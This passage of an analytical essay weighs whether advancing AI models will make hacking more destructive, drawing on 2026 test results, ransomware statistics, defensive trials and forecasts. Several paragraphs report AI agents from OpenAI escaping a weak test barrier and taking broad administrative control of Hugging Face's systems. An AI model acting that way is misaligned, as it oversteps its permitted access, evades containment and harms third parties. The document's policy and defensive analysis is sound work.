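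Cost is unlikely to keep attackers away either. Zhuo and colleagues argue that because skilled labour was scarce, attackers had to choose between focusing on a few valuable targets and attacking thousands crudely. Agents make it cheap to tailor an attack to each victim, so attackers can profit even if most attacks fail. This would expose small and unusual systems that were never worth an expert's time.

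A rough calculation supports them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardened network cost $168. The average ransom demand in the third quarter of 2026 was $602,400, according to figures from the research firm Comparitech reported in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). If one in ten victims paid in full, an attacker would cover the computing costs by breaking into about one target in 360. This understates the attacker's total costs, because the AISI runs started inside the network and a ransomware group also has to negotiate with victims and hide the money. But it suggests that computing would be a small part of the total.

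### From test networks to defended ones

Cheap attempts are useless if defenders stop nearly all of them. The tests offer little support for premise 3, because nobody was monitoring the networks that the best models took over.

NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". According to Martin, it reasons that defenders own or operate the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. An intruder has to work out what normal activity looks like, and one mistake may raise an alarm. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British case study of using AI for defence, cautions that tests in artificial environments are a limited guide to real-world use. The centre was writing about finding and fixing flaws, but the same caution applies to attacks.

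Some practitioners also doubt how much the recorded incidents prove. Luke Connolly of the antivirus company Emsisoft thinks there is some self-promotion in the AI companies' accounts of escaped agents. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who joked that OpenAI had given its agents a path to the internet and blocked it "with a wet paper bag". If the barrier was that weak, the agents needed little skill to get past it.

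The joke is about OpenAI's barrier, but the agents also got through Hugging Face's and gained wide administrative control before Hugging Face cut them off. OpenAI had missed its own chance to stop them. According to Axios, it admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An agent that leaves plenty of evidence can still succeed if nobody acts on that evidence in time.

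Real networks are also full of systems that outsiders don't recognise, which is partly why Trey Ford objects that an agent can map a network without knowing which machines matter. Zhuo and colleagues argue instead that agents can read a victim's documents, find its most valuable assets and adapt the attack to them, though they tested none of this. The Taiwanese case shows that agents can find their way around unfamiliar government systems well enough to steal records, but shutting down an important service would require them to understand much more about how the organisation works.

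Premise 3 is therefore probably true of many ordinary company networks, which have some protection but nobody monitoring them at night. There is too little evidence to say confidently whether it is true of organisations with an alert security team.

### From intrusion to damage

An attacker who fully controls a network still needs a reason to damage it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Most criminals want money, and a ransomware group has to threaten damage it can undo, because a victim whose systems are beyond repair has less reason to pay. Zhuo and colleagues expect a great increase in automated attacks, but they also assume that the attacker wants to make the most profit across many victims rather than do the most damage to one.

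States have more reason to disrupt each other's infrastructure. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations supporting it in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75 per cent of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). But a state may prefer to spy, or to save its access for a war, because a destructive attack invites retaliation and reveals how the attacker got in.

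Connolly suspects that current AI models are not yet much use in real destructive attacks, because two countries with long experience of hacking have attacked data centres physically. Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates with drones in March 2026, and Russia has been physically attacking Ukrainian ones. A cyberattack would have been more precise and probably cheaper.

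There are other explanations. Explosives destroy the machines themselves, and Amazon reported that it couldn't restore access to the data and resources in the affected centres. A cyberattack might have left the owner able to rebuild from backups. Iran's strikes also came a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The example does show that a country at war may have more reliable means of destruction than hacking, so better hacking tools would add less to the damage than one might expect.

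Other targets are far easier to disrupt. Connolly describes attacks on dozens of water, wastewater and energy facilities across at least 12 American states in the third quarter of 2026. In July, the FBI warned that attackers were targeting internet-accessible programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other equipment. Nobody has established who was responsible, though Iran is a prime suspect. There is no sign that the attackers needed AI. Town water systems often have small budgets and no security specialist. An AI agent wouldn't need Astra's skill to find more such controllers, so the number of people willing to attack them may matter more than the quality of the best model.

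NCSC thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology like this at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Martin reports that NCSC also thinks it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by then. Both forecasts could come true without models attacking hardened targets.

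Criminals may already have automated a disruptive attack. In July 2026, researchers identified JadePuffer, which they believe was the first ransomware campaign driven entirely by AI, according to Coker. Ransomware locks files as well as stealing them, so a model that can run such a campaign can both break into an organisation and disrupt it. That is enough for the weaker form of premise 4. There is still no example of attackers using AI to break machinery or keep essential services down for weeks, as the stronger form requires.

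### Attack numbers in 2026

If AI were already making hacking more destructive, we would expect the number of attacks to rise. Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks claimed by ransomware groups between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter. That was 27 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company NCC counted 1,073 victims in August alone, most often in industry.

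These counts depend heavily on what criminals claim. Victims have confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks, or about 9 per cent. Some groups exaggerate, and many victims keep quiet. The rise could be partly an illusion if more new groups are exaggerating to build a reputation. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports that the security company Check Point found more groups claiming victims than before, with the ten largest responsible for less than half of the activity. We would expect this if AI let less skilled people start ransomware groups, but also if large groups broke up.

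Insurers' records avoid the problem of false claims. Ransomware cases that clients reported to Beazley Security, or that it investigated, rose about 38 per cent in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026). Among cases where Beazley could tell how the attackers got in, the share that began with an exploited internet-facing service doubled from 14 to 28 per cent. If the other cases followed the same pattern and the 38 per cent is a rise on the previous quarter, such attacks became about 2.8 times as common (1.38 × 2) and account for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in these services. But a single widespread flaw could produce the same result, and one quarter's figures from one insurer can't show which explanation is right.

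The British figures show no such jump. NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, or about four a week, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate was still about four a week when Richard Horne, NCSC's head, gave a speech that year. So the number of these incidents more than doubled before the first reported campaign run mostly by an agent, then stayed level as models improved. In November, according to Martin, experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered vulnerabilities.

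Attempts to measure AI's share directly are weak. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reports a survey in which 84 per cent of ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI, but most victims have no way of knowing how an attacker wrote an email or a program. Coker treats AI only as a possible explanation for the record quarter, and the data support little more than that. Ransomware attacks increased in 2026, but there is no good evidence yet that the average attack did more damage or that AI caused most of the increase.

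### Defence and patching

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, and they can search first. Suppose a model finds 80 per cent of the flaws in a program. If the program's developer uses the model before release and fixes what it finds, an attacker with the same model may find almost nothing. Even if the attacker's search were independent of the developer's, it would find only 80 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent, or 16 per cent of the original flaws. The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker has a better model, and it disappears if the developer never searches.

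Searching code for weaknesses has become cheap. In its trial, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre had teams from nine British government organisations scan their public code with leading models for a month. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, not counting the time of the people who checked the results. Some of the weaknesses could have let outsiders bypass logins or run their own code, though other defences already limited the harm some of them could do. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

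The teams got their best results by giving models narrow tasks within a fixed process, and found that many models near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. This helps defenders who lack access to the best models, but attackers don't need the best models to scan code either. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. The British trial suggests that unequal access matters less for finding ordinary flaws, though it may matter more for difficult exploits and for responding to attacks by the strongest agents.

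Defenders can also try to remove whole classes of flaw. One way is formal verification, which means writing a computer-checked proof that a program has a certain security property. Such a proof covers every input within stated limits, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Writing these proofs by hand is slow and takes expertise, so AI could make them much more common.

A proof might show only that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, which leaves out larger inputs and other kinds of flaw. No proof about a program helps when an employee gives away a password. Still, this kind of defence could outlast improvements in the attackers' models, because no attacker, however skilled, can find a flaw that the program doesn't have.

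UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with NCSC, lists three ways for defenders to use AI: making systems harder to attack, improving detection and investigation, and automating the response. The government trial and formal proofs are both examples of the first. Martin reports that the British government is now spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents. The network will start by detecting and blocking attacks, but nobody yet knows whether it will work.

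Even if defenders found every vulnerability, they would still need to get the fixes installed. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre notes that "finding isn't the same as fixing", and its teams produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. After a maker writes a fix, every customer has to install it. NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often used vulnerabilities for which victims hadn't installed an available fix in time. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including keeping old systems running after their makers stopped supporting them.

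AI could make slow patching much more dangerous by reducing the time attackers need to turn a published flaw into an exploit. Suppose half of all organisations install a fix within 30 days, half of the rest within another 30, and so on. If attackers need 30 days to develop an exploit, 50 per cent of organisations are still exposed when it is ready, compared with about 98 per cent if a model can do it in one day. The fix can also help attackers, because it shows what was wrong with the old version. Astra's results on ExploitBench suggest that the best models are already good at using this information.

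The number of fixes is growing too. The Linux kernel project repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in 2026, and large technology companies now fix hundreds in one update, according to Martin. ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned of such a "patch wave" in May. Some organisations can install updates automatically, but others, such as a hospital whose scanner runs on old software, have to test each update or can't install it at all.

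Some defenders will therefore probably keep pace while others fall behind. A large software company that checks its code before release may become harder to attack. The organisations most at risk are those that depend on old equipment and have nobody to maintain it, including many operators of critical infrastructure.

### Forecasts of the damage

Forecasts of damage depend on all five premises, because forecasters have to judge attackers and defenders as well as models. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to predict the cybercrime losses that people would report to the FBI. Reported losses had more than doubled, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table gives the median forecasts from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

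| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress to 2030 | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress to 2030 | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The experts forecast that rapid progress would increase losses in 2031 by about half. Even this implies growth of 22 per cent a year after 2025, slower than the roughly 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. They gave a one-in-four chance that losses under rapid progress would reach $93 billion or more. Many of them expected deception, such as fake videos and personalised messages, to be a main cause of the losses, so the forecast is only partly about the kind of hacking that ranges test. They also made their forecasts before the Hugging Face intrusion and the release of Astra.

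Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Experts thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16 per cent by then. Cyberattacks were among the most commonly expected causes, along with errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

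In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1 per cent chance, and it didn't happen. But the models of the time could barely do beginners' hacking tasks, so this result is no guide to the risk in 2027.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) set a much lower bar. A two-hour outage of a G20 country's critical infrastructure before July 2026 would have been enough, and AI-written emails could have counted as substantial use of AI. The question still resolved as no. The forecasters' final forecast of 4 per cent deserves little credit, since they gave it when the question was about to close. The result suggests that disruptive AI attacks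 by states were rare or well hidden in the first half of 2026, but we can't tell which, because a yes required someone to publicly identify both the state and the use of AI before the deadline.

### If a premise fails

If the best closed models stopped improving today, attacks would probably still become more common for a year or two while open-weight models caught up. After that, attackers' models would no longer improve, and defenders could use equally good models to search their software for flaws until they found no new ones. The harm might then fall below today's level.

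Premise 2 can now fail only for future models, because nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even if developers published nothing more capable and no closed model leaked, criminals would have these models and whatever fine-tuning could add to them, which would be enough for many more attacks on neglected networks. States could also develop better models of their own, and an AI company's agents could attack someone during a test.

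If instead success in tests doesn't carry over to defended systems, banks and large technology companies would be fairly safe, and attackers would concentrate on clinics, schools and town water systems. Some of those attacks could kill people. But an attack that shut down a national payment system or electricity grid would remain about as unlikely as it is now, unless the operators had neglected their defences.

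If intruders couldn't or wouldn't cause serious damage, more intrusions would mean more theft and spying. The victims' systems would keep running, but many more intruders would have access they hadn't yet used to do such damage. If they lacked only the motive, a war could give them one within days.

Hacking could become less destructive even as models improve if defenders keep pace and use the same models to fix flaws that attackers have relied on for decades. Customers who install software updates would benefit first. Owners of equipment that can't be updated would benefit last, and an attacker could still seriously harm them with an open-weight model that is already available.
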